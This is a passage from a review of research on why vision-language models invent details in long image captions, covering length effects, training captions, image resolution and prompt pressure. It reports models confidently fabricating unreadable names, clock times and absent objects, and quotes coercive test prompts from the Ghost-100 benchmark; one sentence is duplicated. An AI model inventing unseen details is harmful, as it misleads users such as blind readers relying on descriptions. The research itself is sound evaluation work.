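The model's fitted line predicts about 17% for all four. The question about "the scene" produced half that, and with 256 captions per instruction, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The word "scene" may have led the model to write about setting and mood, which CHAIR ignores, but nobody tested this. The low rate didn't carry over to most other models. In seven of them, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the same question produced the highest CHAIR_I of all 25 instructions, though sometimes only by a little.

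Gemini-Pro-Vision is a different kind of exception. Its error rate ranged from 2% to 5% for captions of under 20 words and was 6.2% for those of 43 words. It hardly rose after that, reaching 7.2% for the longest captions, which averaged 135 words. A straight line through these points slopes upwards mainly because the shortest captions were so accurate.

The high correlations also describe averages over 256 captions, which smooth out differences between photos. They don't mean that the length of a single caption would predict its errors as precisely.

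Wei and colleagues noticed that inventions were more common in captions containing phrases like "also", "including", "such as" and "in addition", which they called "hallucinogenic words". In a further experiment, they blocked ten models from using these words. At 80 words, the average CHAIR_I fell from 12.5% to 11.0%. The slope of the line fell from 0.12 to 0.10 points per word, so most of the increase with length remained. Once a model has written "there is also a", it has to name something, and blocking the phrase removes that requirement.

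### Running out of things to describe

Zheng, Qian and colleagues argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025) that models invent detail because they try to give a complete description that stays consistent with what they have already written and doesn't repeat it, not because of the number of words itself. In their account, when a model has mentioned everything it can recognise, it adds objects that would plausibly be there.

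They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 MSCOCO photos. For each object in a response, they recorded its relative position, which is 0 at the start of the response and 1 at the end. In ordinary descriptions, invented objects tended to come late. The researchers then reduced what was left to describe, in two ways:

- They cropped each photo to a central square with about a third of the original area, and updated the list of objects to match.
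- They kept the whole photo, but put two sentences describing it in the prompt and asked for other details.

Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier in the response. Adding more descriptive sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still. This is hard to explain if models simply start inventing objects after a certain number of words.

The cropping result is also hard to blame on small objects. LLaVA-1.5 resizes its input to the same number of pixels whether or not someone has cropped it, so whatever remains in the crop reaches the image encoder at a larger size. (Objects cut off at the edge may be harder to recognise, though.)

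However, an earlier average position for invented objects doesn't mean that the model invented more of them. For example, if a response mentions ten evenly spaced objects and the eighth and tenth are invented, their average position is 0.9. If the first four objects are moved into the prompt and the model writes the remaining six exactly as before, the invented objects are now fourth and sixth out of six. Their average position falls to 0.83, although the model has invented nothing more. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models first mention what they recognise and then guess, but it doesn't show that asking for "other details" raises the number of guesses.

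Zheng and colleagues also compared attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the image as it writes a word. When a model named a real object, its attention usually concentrated on the region containing that object, but when it invented one, its attention was spread out. The maps for two invented objects in the same response also resembled each other more than the maps for two real ones did.

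In a further test, the researchers collected descriptions of each photo using five different prompts and checked which invented objects recurred. On average, only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared under just one prompt. This figure counts every mention, so an object that appeared under all five prompts counts five times. The inventions for a given photo are therefore fairly stable across different wordings of the prompt. This is consistent with plausible guesses based on the scene, but a dark bag that looks like a dog would also recur, as would a real object that the annotators had missed.

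### Suppressing the likely guesses

If inventions are this predictable, it should be possible to anticipate them. Zheng and colleagues built a method called HalTrapper that does so without retraining the model:

1. The model describes the image. When it tries to stop, the software replaces the end marker with "There is also", forcing it to name one more object, which is likely to be invented.
2. The software flags any object in the original description whose attention map resembles the map for the forced object.
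3. A separate prompt asks the model to imagine what lies outside the frame. The software flags objects that the model imagines there, unless the model also lists them as visible.
4. The model writes the description again, and the software lowers the scores of words that the flagged objects make more likely.

The last step runs the model twice for each token, with and without the flagged words in its input:

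adjusted score = 2 × normal score − score with the flagged words added

If mentioning the suspects makes a word much more likely, that word gets a lower adjusted score. Words that the image strongly supports should score well whether or not the suspects are mentioned.

With LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_I fell from 14.6% to 11.9%, and CHAIR_S from 52.2% to 41.6%. The average length stayed at about 100, and the model still mentioned 80% of the real objects. Qwen-VL-Chat improved from 13.5% to 10.2%, while MiniGPT-4 improved by four points with one way of choosing words and by only 0.1 points with another.

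The same model can write an equally long description with fewer invented details, so length alone doesn't determine the error rate. This result is weaker evidence for the explanation about completeness, because penalising likely mistakes should reduce them whatever their cause. More than four-fifths of LLaVA-1.5's original error rate also remained.

### Asking about each object separately

Another possibility is that the model gradually relies more on its own text and less on the image. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, proposed this after finding that the usual warning signs of an invention disappear late in a caption. They asked LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, to describe photos "in a very detailed manner", and had people label each object as real or invented. They then tried several ways of telling the two apart:

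- confidence, meaning the probability that the model gave to the object's name as it wrote it
- consistency, meaning how many of 40 randomly varied captions of the same photo mentioned the object
- a separate object detector
- isolation, which means asking the same model "Is there a … in the photo?" without showing it the caption.

After about the 192nd token, the model's confidence was as high for invented objects as for real ones, and it repeated both equally often, so neither confidence nor consistency distinguished them any longer.

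Isolation worked best overall. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invention looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object, was 81%, compared with 74% for consistency, 62% for the detector and 58% for confidence (50% would be guessing). Still, using isolation to catch 95% of the inventions would have meant wrongly flagging 72% of the real objects. Isolation resembles the test of asking for the same detail under a different request. The model often gave a better answer about an object without the caption, so weak vision can't explain all of the errors, though it probably explains some.

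There is mixed support for the idea that models rely less on the image as their descriptions get longer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention to the image fell as responses grew. But when Zheng and colleagues used the share of attention on the image to detect details LLaVA-1.5 had invented, they got an AUROC of 45%, which is no better than guessing. Where the attention went within the image was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 82%.

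Lee and colleagues built a system that corrects captions by checking claims in isolation. A language model splits the caption into single claims, a vision-language model judges each one true or false from the image, and the language model rewrites the caption. The share of true claims in LLaVA-NeXT's captions rose from 60% to 72%, as judged by GPT-4o using the image and a human-written description. The captions lost little information, which suggests that many of the false claims had only added length. Using the captions alone, another model could answer 48% of detailed questions about the photos before correction and 47% after.

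### The middle sentences can be the worst

For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 sentences from captions by ten models and had human annotators judge whether each was correct. Errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences. The first sentence was the most reliable for every model, and the error rate fell after the sixth. This differs from what would be expected if errors built up as a model writes, since the last sentences would then be the least reliable.

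Saito and colleagues suggest that this reflects what each sentence is for. The first usually gives an overview of the image, the next few describe details, and the last ones often give a general conclusion. A closing remark that the scene looks peaceful, for example, contains little that an annotator could mark as wrong.

This may be consistent with the earlier finding that invented objects come late. A sentence that mentions no objects counts as correct in HalDec-Bench but doesn't affect a measure that covers only objects. The last few objects in a caption could therefore be unreliable even if the last few sentences are mostly correct. The models also differ. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2023, while HalDec-Bench includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

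| Model | Sentences per caption | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 8.2% |
| CogVLM | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 (109B) | 7.4 | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72B) | 6.9 | 19.1% |
| ShareGPT captioner | 8.8 | 26.6% |

The model that wrote the most sentences made the most errors, but length did not predict the rest of the ranking well. CogVLM wrote the shortest captions, yet made slightly more errors per sentence than GPT-4o, which wrote nearly twice as many sentences.

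These rates probably miss many of the details that models invent when instructions ask for too much detail. Annotators marked a sentence "unknown" if it described an object too small for them to recognise, and Saito and colleagues excluded those sentences. Some of the prompts also told the models to describe only what was clearly visible. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how ordinary descriptive errors are distributed than of what models do when asked for more detail than they can see.

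Saito and colleagues also found that models grading one sentence at a time gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The models weren't shown where each sentence came from, so they were presumably responding to the generic style of opening sentences. A study of caption length that relies on such graders could overlook early errors and make the later part of a caption look worse by comparison. HalDec-Bench's comparison of sentence positions avoids this problem because people labeled the sentences.

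### Longer captions without a higher error rate

Training can also reduce how much errors increase with length. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a version of LLaVA-NeXT given extra training against hallucination had a lower error rate at 80% of the maximum response length than the original model had at 40%. Error rates still rose with length in both models, but much less after the extra training.

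In *EVA-Cap*, Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the hallucination rate barely rose as captions got longer. They trained a model to describe short videos with sound, so their results may not fully apply to photos, but the captions were far longer than those in LeHaCE. They grouped the captions by length and calculated a hallucination rate for each group. They compared their model with an earlier one, DiaDem.

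| Model | Under 700 tokens | 700 to 999 tokens | 1,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Cap | 17.4% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| DiaDem | 18.6% | 17.7% | 14.9% |

These groups contain different videos, and those with long captions may have been easier to describe accurately. A comparison from the model's training avoids that problem by using the same test videos throughout. Shi and colleagues rewarded the model for mentioning more of the events in each video. Its captions grew from an average of 633 tokens to 748, while the number of hallucinations per 1,000 tokens went from 8.2 to 8.1.

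Even at a constant rate, longer captions contain more errors in total. Multiplying the rate by the average length gives about 5.2 hallucinations per caption before this training and 6.1 after it. The total may matter more than the rate to a blind user who relies on every statement in a description.

Shi and colleagues also tried adding a reward for precision. The captions shrank to 625 tokens and had fewer hallucinations in total, but the rate rose to 8.9 per 1,000 tokens and the model missed more events.

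A stronger model can give more detail and also be more accurate. When Lee and colleagues gave eight models the same request for a very detailed description, 79% of GPT-4V's claims were true, compared with 56% of LLaVA-1.5's. GPT-4V's captions also answered 53% of the detailed questions, compared with 31% for LLaVA-1.5's. Idefics2 had the highest share of true claims, 85%, but its captions answered only 13% of the questions.

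### What else changes with length

Length and error can be correlated because a third factor affects both. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) is a clear example. Wang and Li gave 856 chest X-rays to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and analysed 15,408 responses. Responses with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Across individual responses, length and hallucination were moderately correlated (0.44).

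But the responses answered three different requests. One asked whether a particular finding was present, one asked for a description of all visible findings, and one asked for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. The yes/no answers averaged 299 characters and the diagnoses 1,876. Among the five models that write free text, hallucination rates were 21% to 65% for the yes/no questions and above 96% for the diagnoses.

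Much of the correlation could therefore reflect the difficulty of the request. Asking for a differential diagnosis of a normal X-ray presupposes that there is something to diagnose, and the answer would probably go wrong at any length. When the request was the same, longer responses weren't always worse. GPT-5.1's descriptions were about 70% longer than Gemini 3 Flash's, but 87% of them contained a hallucination, compared with 96% of Gemini's. (Wang and Li also count a missed finding as a hallucination, so these rates aren't comparable with CHAIR scores.)

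Invented detail could also make descriptions longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which covers text-only models, reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer. It suggests that a model that has made something up adds context and elaboration to keep the answer coherent. Image captions could grow in the same way. A model that has invented a dog might go on to describe the dog's collar and what the dog is looking at.

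LeHaCE avoids some of these problems, since every instruction was a request to describe the same photos. But it can't separate the effect of a caption's length from the effect of what the extra words describe. People usually describe the main subject first and the background later, and models trained on their captions do much the same. So the objects that appear only in longer captions are likely to be smaller, blurrier or partly hidden. The line for mPLUG-Owl2 would look the same whether the model had stopped relying on the image after 50 words or had reached objects that were hard to make out.

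## Experiments that change what the model can see or was trained to describe

Researchers can test the role of weak vision more directly by keeping the request the same and changing either the image or the training captions. Zhai and colleagues tried both in 2023. Sharper images led to fewer invented objects, and they concluded that models learn to guess when training captions name things the image encoder can't recognise. Later work supports the finding about sharper images, including for current models, but supports the explanation about captions much less strongly.

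### How captions could teach a model to guess

GPT-4 wrote the detailed captions that LLaVA trained on, but it had no access to the photos. It worked from MSCOCO's short captions and lists of objects, and was instructed to include the listed objects. Zhai and colleagues inspected some of the results and found that GPT-4 had not added objects of its own. But some of the listed objects were hard even for a person to find. In a photo of an orange trolley on a city street, the list includes people who are barely visible through a window. In a photo of a room with a television, the only sign of the listed person is a knee or two at the edge of the scene, and GPT-4's caption describes someone behind the dining table, perhaps waiting for a turn at a video game.

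If the knees are too small for the image encoder to recognise, training still adjusts the model to make "person" more probable at that point in the caption. The model can't use the image to predict the word, so it learns to predict it from the words around it, such as "TV" and "video game controllers". When someone asks for a detailed description of a different living room, the same words make "person" probable even if the room is empty. Zhai and colleagues call such associations "parametric knowledge" because they are stored in the model's parameters, as opposed to "contextual knowledge", which comes from the image.

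If this explanation is right, sharper images should reduce invented detail, because the encoder could recognise more of the objects that the captions name. Removing mentions of unrecognisable objects from the training captions should help too. A larger language model should make less difference, since it wouldn't make the knees easier to see.

### Sharper images, larger language models and more captions

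Zhai and colleagues compared models using CCEval, their test of detailed captions for 100 photos. These were the main results:

| What changed | Version | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input resolution (LLaVA 13B) | 112 px | 21.7% | 79% | 110 |
| | 224 px | 19.3% | 74% | 113 |
| | 336 px | 16.0% | 64% | 109 |
| Language model (LLaVA) | 7B | 25.3% | 82% | 110 |
| | 13B | 23.8% | 79% | 108 |
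| | 33B | 21.8% | 82% | 107 |
| Language model (InstructBLIP) | 7B | 22.3% | 72% | 108 |
| | 13B | 16.7% | 64% | 102 |
| Training examples (LLaVA 7B) | 80,000 | 19.7% | 72% | 92 |
| | 158,000 | 25.3% | 82% | 110 |
| | 2.4 million | 23.3% | 87% | 297 |

Tripling the resolution from 112 to 336 pixels cut the share of invented objects by about a quarter. The captions stayed about the same length and mentioned about nine objects each, so the model didn't improve by saying less. Between 112 and 224 pixels, only the amount of detail changed, because the researchers shrank each photo to 112 pixels and enlarged it again to 224, giving the same encoder an image of the same size. The 336-pixel setting used a different version of the encoder, which also produces more visual tokens. With only 100 photos, either step on its own could be due to chance, but the total fall of nearly 6 points probably isn't.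 In a later test with LLaVA-1.5, feeding the photo to the encoder in nine separate squares also lowered CHAIR_I, from 17.8% to 15.5%.

The results give mixed support to the paper's conclusion that larger language models help only a little. LLaVA improved by 3.5 points when its language model grew almost fivefold, but InstructBLIP improved by 5.6 points when its language model doubled in size. That is as much as LLaVA gained from tripling the resolution.

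The comparison of training sets is the weakest part of the evidence. The headings of the two CHAIR columns in the paper's table appear to be swapped, because two of the same models appear in other tables with the figures reversed. With the headings corrected, as in the table above, CHAIR_S rises with each larger dataset, but CHAIR_I rises and then falls. The largest dataset also tripled the length of the captions and doubled the number of objects they mentioned, from 9 to 18. Mentioning more objects alone raises CHAIR_S, so the 87% doesn't show that more training data made the model more likely to guess. That model also mentioned 47% of the objects in the photos, compared with 34% for the model trained on 158,000 examples. The explanation is about how visible the objects are, and the datasets didn't vary that in a controlled way.

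### Marking the guesses and suppressing them

To test the explanation more directly, Zhai and colleagues changed which objects the training captions named. They ran RAM, a separate image-recognition model, on the MSCOCO photos and assumed that LLaVA's encoder would miss any listed object that RAM missed. GPT-4 then wrote 10,000 captions using only the objects that RAM had found. The researchers also kept 23,000 of the original captions, which named both objects that RAM had found and objects it had missed.

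They froze LLaVA and trained one small added layer on the two sets. Just before the model chooses each word, the layer changes the vector v that determines the choice:

adjusted vector = v + ε × Wv

W is a matrix of learned weights. The control parameter ε was −1 during training on the captions that mentioned only detected objects and +1 during training on the original captions. After training, a user can set ε to any value between −1 and +1.

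For the 7B model, CHAIR_I was 26.6% at +1 and 20.9% at −1, compared with 25.3% for unmodified LLaVA. Coverage hardly changed. The captions at −1 were also longer (134 words against 109), so the model invented fewer objects while writing more. This is some of the best evidence that training captions matter, although GPT-4's new captions may have differed from the old ones in style, not only in the objects they named. The score didn't improve as steadily as the formula suggests, since +0.5 was slightly worse than +1. A 13B version with sharper input did much better, with CHAIR_I falling from 14.6% at +1 to 6.4% at −1. But its training captions had brackets around the objects RAM had missed, and CCEval's standard prompt tells GPT-4 to ignore anything in brackets, so part of that drop may come from the scoring.

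The paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction in hallucination, comes from a different experiment. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned all of LLaVA 7B on the bracketed captions, and it learned to put brackets around some objects in its own captions. In scoring those captions, they didn't count errors inside brackets as hallucinations but did include the bracketed objects in the total. By this method, CHAIR_I fell from 25.3% to 14.0%. Leaving the bracketed objects out altogether gives 17.1%.

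About 64% of the bracketed objects were invented. Counting these, the model invented roughly 2.4 objects per caption, as many as LLaVA did before the fine-tuning, but it bracketed nearly half of its inventions. That could be useful to someone who sees the brackets, and it shows that the model had learned something about which objects were likely to be guesses.

### Captions matched to what a model knows

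Liu and colleagues came to a similar view in 2023 while building LLaVA-1.5. They reported that the model hallucinated much less when its input resolution was raised to 448 pixels, even though its training captions were no more accurate. Many researchers had assumed that mistakes in those captions caused hallucination. Liu and colleagues suggested that a model can tolerate a few mistakes, but "learns to hallucinate" when too many of its captions describe details it can't discern. They gave no figures for captions, and the higher resolution barely affected POPE scores, with the adversarial score rising from 84.5 to 85.0.

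*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) also presents the opposing view that training captions contain too little detail about positions, attributes and minor objects, so models never learn to connect those words with what is in the image. Both views could be true, since a caption can name a barely visible traffic light and still omit the colour of the car in front.

Yanuka and colleagues tested the first view by tailoring the captions to each model, a method they call KnowAda. They used their repeated questions to find the details that a model got wrong more than 20% of the time. Gemini then removed those details from the captions or made them vaguer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the result. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the original human-written captions. Annotators checked the individual statements in the models' captions of 20 images:

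| Model | False statements | Words per caption | Reference details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 33% → 17% | 109 → 55 | 48% → 32% |
| TinyLLaVA | 52% → 35% | 100 → 53 | 31% → 23% |
| PaliGemma | 20% → 18% | 62 → 65 | 43% → 39% |

The share of LLaVA's statements that were false fell by half, but its captions were also half as long and left out more. PaliGemma's captions didn't get shorter, and its error rate hardly changed.

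Yanuka and colleagues also ran a control that removed details at random. With automatic scoring, 47.2% of LLaVA's statements contradicted the reference description after training on the original captions, compared with 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after removal of the unknown details. More than nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from training on less detailed captions. Random removal would also have taken out some details that LLaVA couldn't see, so the result doesn't refute the explanation. But if those details were the main problem, removing them specifically should have lowered the rate by more than one point compared with random removal.

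Detailed captions may also teach a model to keep writing when it would otherwise stop. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, measured the probability that LLaVA-1.5 gave to ending its description after each sentence. The probability rose when they covered the image with noise and fell when they joined a second picture to it. The model's tendency to stop therefore depends partly on how much is left to describe. Ordinary training can weaken that tendency, because it lowers the probability of stopping whenever the training caption continues, even if the model has already described everything it can recognise.

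Yue and colleagues removed this pressure by leaving the end marker out of the calculation except where a caption ended. Further training with the new rule, on the same kind of data as before, cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_I from 15.4% to 11.3%. The average caption shrank from 101 words to 76, but the share of real objects it mentioned fell only from 77% to 74%. This suggests that detailed captions cause invention partly by teaching models to write for too long, and not only by teaching them to associate one object with another. The drop in CHAIR_I is about what mPLUG-Owl2's line would predict for a caption that much shorter, although LLaVA-1.5 may have a different slope.

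### Answers that don't depend on the image

A sharper image won't help if the model already receives the information and doesn't use it. *NoLan* (2026) reports tests of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, a version of CLIP, on photos where the full model had hallucinated in answer to POPE's questions. Comparing the encoder's output for the photo with its output for an object's name usually showed whether the object was there. The paper also reports that LLaVA-1.5, when given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, answers that there are seven, and gives the same answer without the picture.

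The CLIP encoder can be right about some objects that a model built on it gets wrong, even when it does worse overall. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP alone got 83% on POPE's random set, compared with 91% for LLaVA.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied how much models' answers depend on visual detail. They gave three small open models the questions from 12 benchmarks and blurred each image in seven steps, until not even the outlines of objects were recognisable. The question stayed the same, so a reasonable request gradually became one for more detail than the image showed. An answer counted as unchanged only if it was the same at every step.

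| Model | Unchanged through every step | Accuracy with sharp images | Accuracy with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.2% | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.7% | 68.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 48.1% | 54.7% | 34.2% |

(The first column of figures gives each benchmark equal weight, and the other two pool all 42,078 questions.)

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answers that some cows are eating hay, when the correct answer is grain. As the picture is blurred more heavily, the model still answers hay, but its explanation shifts from what the picture supposedly shows to what cows usually eat.

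The unchanged answers were mostly right. On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the heaviest blur. About half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks give credit for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

That is true of the blurred images, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the sharp ones. Imagine a model that answers 93% of yes/no questions correctly when the photos are sharp and says "no" to everything when they are blurred. If half of its original answers were "no", those answers stay the same and about 93% of them are right, even though the model needed the sharp photos to get them right. Its overall accuracy on the blurred photos would be about 50%, so its results would look much like the real ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged answers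 are a selected group and that some remain justified because enough of the image is still visible.

The text-only results are easier to interpret. With no image, the models gave the same answer as with a sharp one on 44% to 47% of the questions, although some of those matches would occur by chance. The study is also good evidence that these models often keep answering when they can no longer see what the question is about. However, most of the benchmarks ask for yes or no or a choice from a list, which makes it hard for a model not to answer. An open question about a blurred photo might get "I can't tell" more often.

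### Small details in current models

The models in these experiments are small or old, and most of them receive far less detail from a large photo than current models do. More recent tests show that poor resolution still causes errors, but only with smaller details or larger images than before. These tests don't retrain the models, so they can't show whether the training captions also cause errors.

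In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how large letters must be for seven current models to read them. Each image had a random five-character code on a plain grey background, with a red ring around the code so that the model didn't have to search for it. On the smallest images, no model needed capital letters taller than 6 pixels to read half of the codes. On images 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters of 12 pixels and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13, because the companies' software shrinks such images before the model receives them.

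One experiment tested this cause by changing how much Claude's images shrank. On the two largest image sizes, Claude's normal setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels in each direction as the older standard setting. If shrinking were the only problem, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as tall under the older setting. The ratio was 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet on images 8,000 pixels wide, but only about 1.55 on images half that width.

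The models seldom reported reading codes that were far too small. When the letters were less than half the readable height, no model got a code right, but none reported reading more than 14% of them. Random codes may be an unusually easy case for abstention, though, because the language prior is no help in guessing them, whereas it is much more useful for guessing a shop sign or a street name.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. They sent each photo whole, then as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Every question included the choice that the image didn't show enough detail to tell. If a model was right with the tiles and wrong without them, the whole photo had probably lost the relevant detail. The last two columns show what the models answered without the tiles in those cases.

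| Model | Correct, whole photo | Correct, with tiles | Detail lost: "can't tell" | Detail lost: confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 57% | 43% |

(OpenAI's models aren't in the table because its default setting rejected 215 of the photos as too large.)

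All four models chose a specific wrong answer in roughly half of these cases, even though they had an explicit option to decline. Claude usually reported low confidence in its wrong answers, while Gemini never did. The results for real photos are therefore less reassuring than those for the codes. They might also differ without the option to decline, since the waterlily experiment showed that wording can change a model's answer even when it recognises the object.

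Shrinking doesn't fully explain why tiles help. Claude received about half of the photos at full size, and tiles still raised accuracy on those by 12 points for Haiku and 5 for Sonnet. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, offer an explanation. They asked 12 models to mark every instance of a given symbol or object in an image, and two things limited how many the models found. One was the object's width in visual tokens. Gemini 3.8 found 44% of objects 8 pixels wide at its lowest token setting and 71% at its highest, although the pixels were the same. The other was how much the model had to search and report in one reply. With object size held constant, Qwen3-VL found both objects when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96.

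The second limit suggests that a request to describe everything may be harder than a series of narrower requests, even if each object is large enough to recognise. Missing an object is different from inventing one, but false marks also became less common when Shi and colleagues divided architectural drawings into smaller, enlarged views. The share of correct marks rose from 72% to 88% for Gemini 3.8 and from 82% to 92% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1's rise from 93% to 97% could be chance. Some of the false marks were probably misplaced or repeated rather than invented.

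More pixels don't always help, either. GPT-5.6's combined score for finding symbols and avoiding false marks was 0.89 when Shi and colleagues reduced the drawings to 1,600 pixels, but 0.33 when they sent them full-size through its high-resolution mode. In *Simple o3* (2025), higher resolution reduced hallucination and improved document reading, but the model did slightly worse on questions about charts, perhaps because the extra visual tokens made it harder to focus on the important parts.

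Models can also get better at seeing small things without receiving a sharper image. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both get about 1,090 visual tokens per image. To reach 90% accuracy in Shi and colleagues' controlled test, Gemini 3.8 needed objects about three-quarters of a token wide, while Gemini 4 needed objects less than a third of a token wide.

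## Experiments that change only the wording of the request

The opposite approach keeps the image fixed and varies how firmly the prompt demands a detail that is missing or illegible. Changing only the firmness is hard because a firmer prompt often also changes the form of the answer or tells the model what to do when it is unsure.

It is hard to change only the pressure, though, because a firmer prompt often also changes the form of the answer or adds instructions for when the model is unsure.

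### Five ways to ask for an unreadable name

Hong and colleagues built Ghost-100, the collection of synthetic pictures that includes the clock without hands. Its first version has 600 images. Half of them test whether a model will read text that is blurred, blank or gibberish, such as the name on a badge, and the rest test whether it will give the time from a clock or display that doesn't show a valid time. The researchers asked models about each image at five levels of pressure. The table shows the requests for the badge and a set of answers from the paper.

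| Level | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the name "clearly visible"? Answer yes or no. | No. |
| 2 | Please "attempt to transcribe" the name. | It isn't clearly readable, but seems to start with "Nat". |
| 3 | "Accurately transcribe" the name. | "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" |
| 4 | You are "required to provide" the name. | "NATURAL", then a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters |
| 5 | Provide the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". | It can't disclose the name, for privacy reasons. |

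Three open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, gave 3,000 answers each. People decided whether each answer contained a fabrication. GPT-4o-mini then rated its severity from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate fabrication), with 3 for a hedged or partial guess and 4 for a confident, specific one. It was given the prompt and the answer but not the image.

The fabrication rate rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models. It then moved unevenly, falling at level 3 for Qwen3-VL, level 4 for Qwen2-VL and level 5 for MiniCPM-V. The paper shows the rates only in a chart. Severity also jumped at level 2. At level 5 it was still high for the two Qwen models but had dropped for MiniCPM-V.

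### What the five levels actually vary

The jump at level 2 is the largest effect, but level 1 is only a yes/no question, and the correct answer is "No". Level 2 is the first request that gives the model a chance to make up a name, so the jump mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of switching from a yes/no question to a transcription. A better baseline would have been something like "What is the name on the badge, if you can read it?"

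The comparison is still useful for single images. In the badge example, the model's first answer is that the name isn't clearly visible, but when told to transcribe it, the model outputs "NATL GEOGRAPHIC". The first answer shows that the model could detect a problem with the text, so the request must have contributed to the second answer.

The wording also changes in more than one way between the later levels. "Attempt" encourages guessing, and "accurately" may discourage it, which could explain why Qwen3-VL fabricated less at level 3. Because each level has only one wording, the results can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of a particular word.

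Hong and colleagues suggest that the most coercive prompts trigger the models' safety training, which makes them refuse. They conclude that this training makes models better at detecting hostility than "structural coercion" such as a rigid answer format. But the prompts they print don't really test this, because level 4 contains no format requirement and level 5 is bossy but not abusive, although the abstract mentions "toxic demands and rigid formatting constraints".

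Refusals at level 5 are also hard to interpret. The answer about privacy counts as a success because it contains no made-up name, but it implies that there is a name to disclose. A reader would come away believing that the badge was legible. Privacy is no reason to withhold the time, and in one of the paper's clock examples the model answered 3:13 at every level from 2 to 5. In another it gave 10:10 at levels 3 and 4, remarking that clock advertisements often use that time, and then 9:07 at level 5. The 10:10 looks like a language prior at work. (The level-5 clock prompt printed in the paper asks for the "name" on the clock, which may just be a misprint.)

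The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to 4 bits per parameter to fit them on a consumer graphics card. Compression can change a model's behaviour, and the researchers didn't run the uncompressed versions.

### The larger version

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up by the same team, increased Ghost-100 to 800 images and the number of open models to nine. Each of the 200 new images lacks an object that the scene or a person's behaviour suggests, such as a microphone in front of someone speaking at a podium. The follow-up also replaced the human labels with fixed rules.

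Stronger pressure tends to increase fabrication, but not in every model. From pressure level 1 to level 5, the fabrication rate rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL. InternVL2.5's rate stayed between 14% and 15% throughout. The rate for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, rose from 1.5% at level 1 to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to almost zero at level 5.

How often models invented detail also depended on what was missing. Several models almost never reported an absent object, however forceful the prompt, but often supplied text or a time that the image didn't show. At level 5, most models gave a time for nearly every unreadable clock.

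The results for absent objects have a separate problem. At level 4 the prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and at level 5 to answer PRESENT unless it is completely certain that the object is missing. These instructions change the threshold for a "yes" as well as the tone, so a model that follows them isn't necessarily inventing anything. It could assign a 90% probability to there being no microphone on the podium and still answer PRESENT, as instructed.

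The exact rates should also be treated with caution. An automated check found that 83 of the 800 images didn't clearly match their intended design, including about a fifth of the digital displays and about a fifth of the scenes in which someone's behaviour implies an object. The published rates include these images. Some of the paper's averages are also inconsistent. InternVL2.5's average rate is 3.4% in the text but 14.4% in the table. Gemma 4's is given as 2.05%, but it must be at least 2.7% if its rate at one of the five levels was 13.5%.

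### Questions that take an object for granted

A request can also create pressure without any change of tone, simply by assuming that something is there. Khayatan and colleagues measured this with HalluScope, the benchmark that includes the question about the batter's missing cap. It has two sets of 3,000 MSCOCO photos, which differ in where the list of candidate objects came from. Each photo comes with four questions:

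- whether an object that is in the photo is present (a baseball bat)
- whether a randomly chosen absent object is present (a statue)
- whether a plausible absent object is present (a baseball cap)
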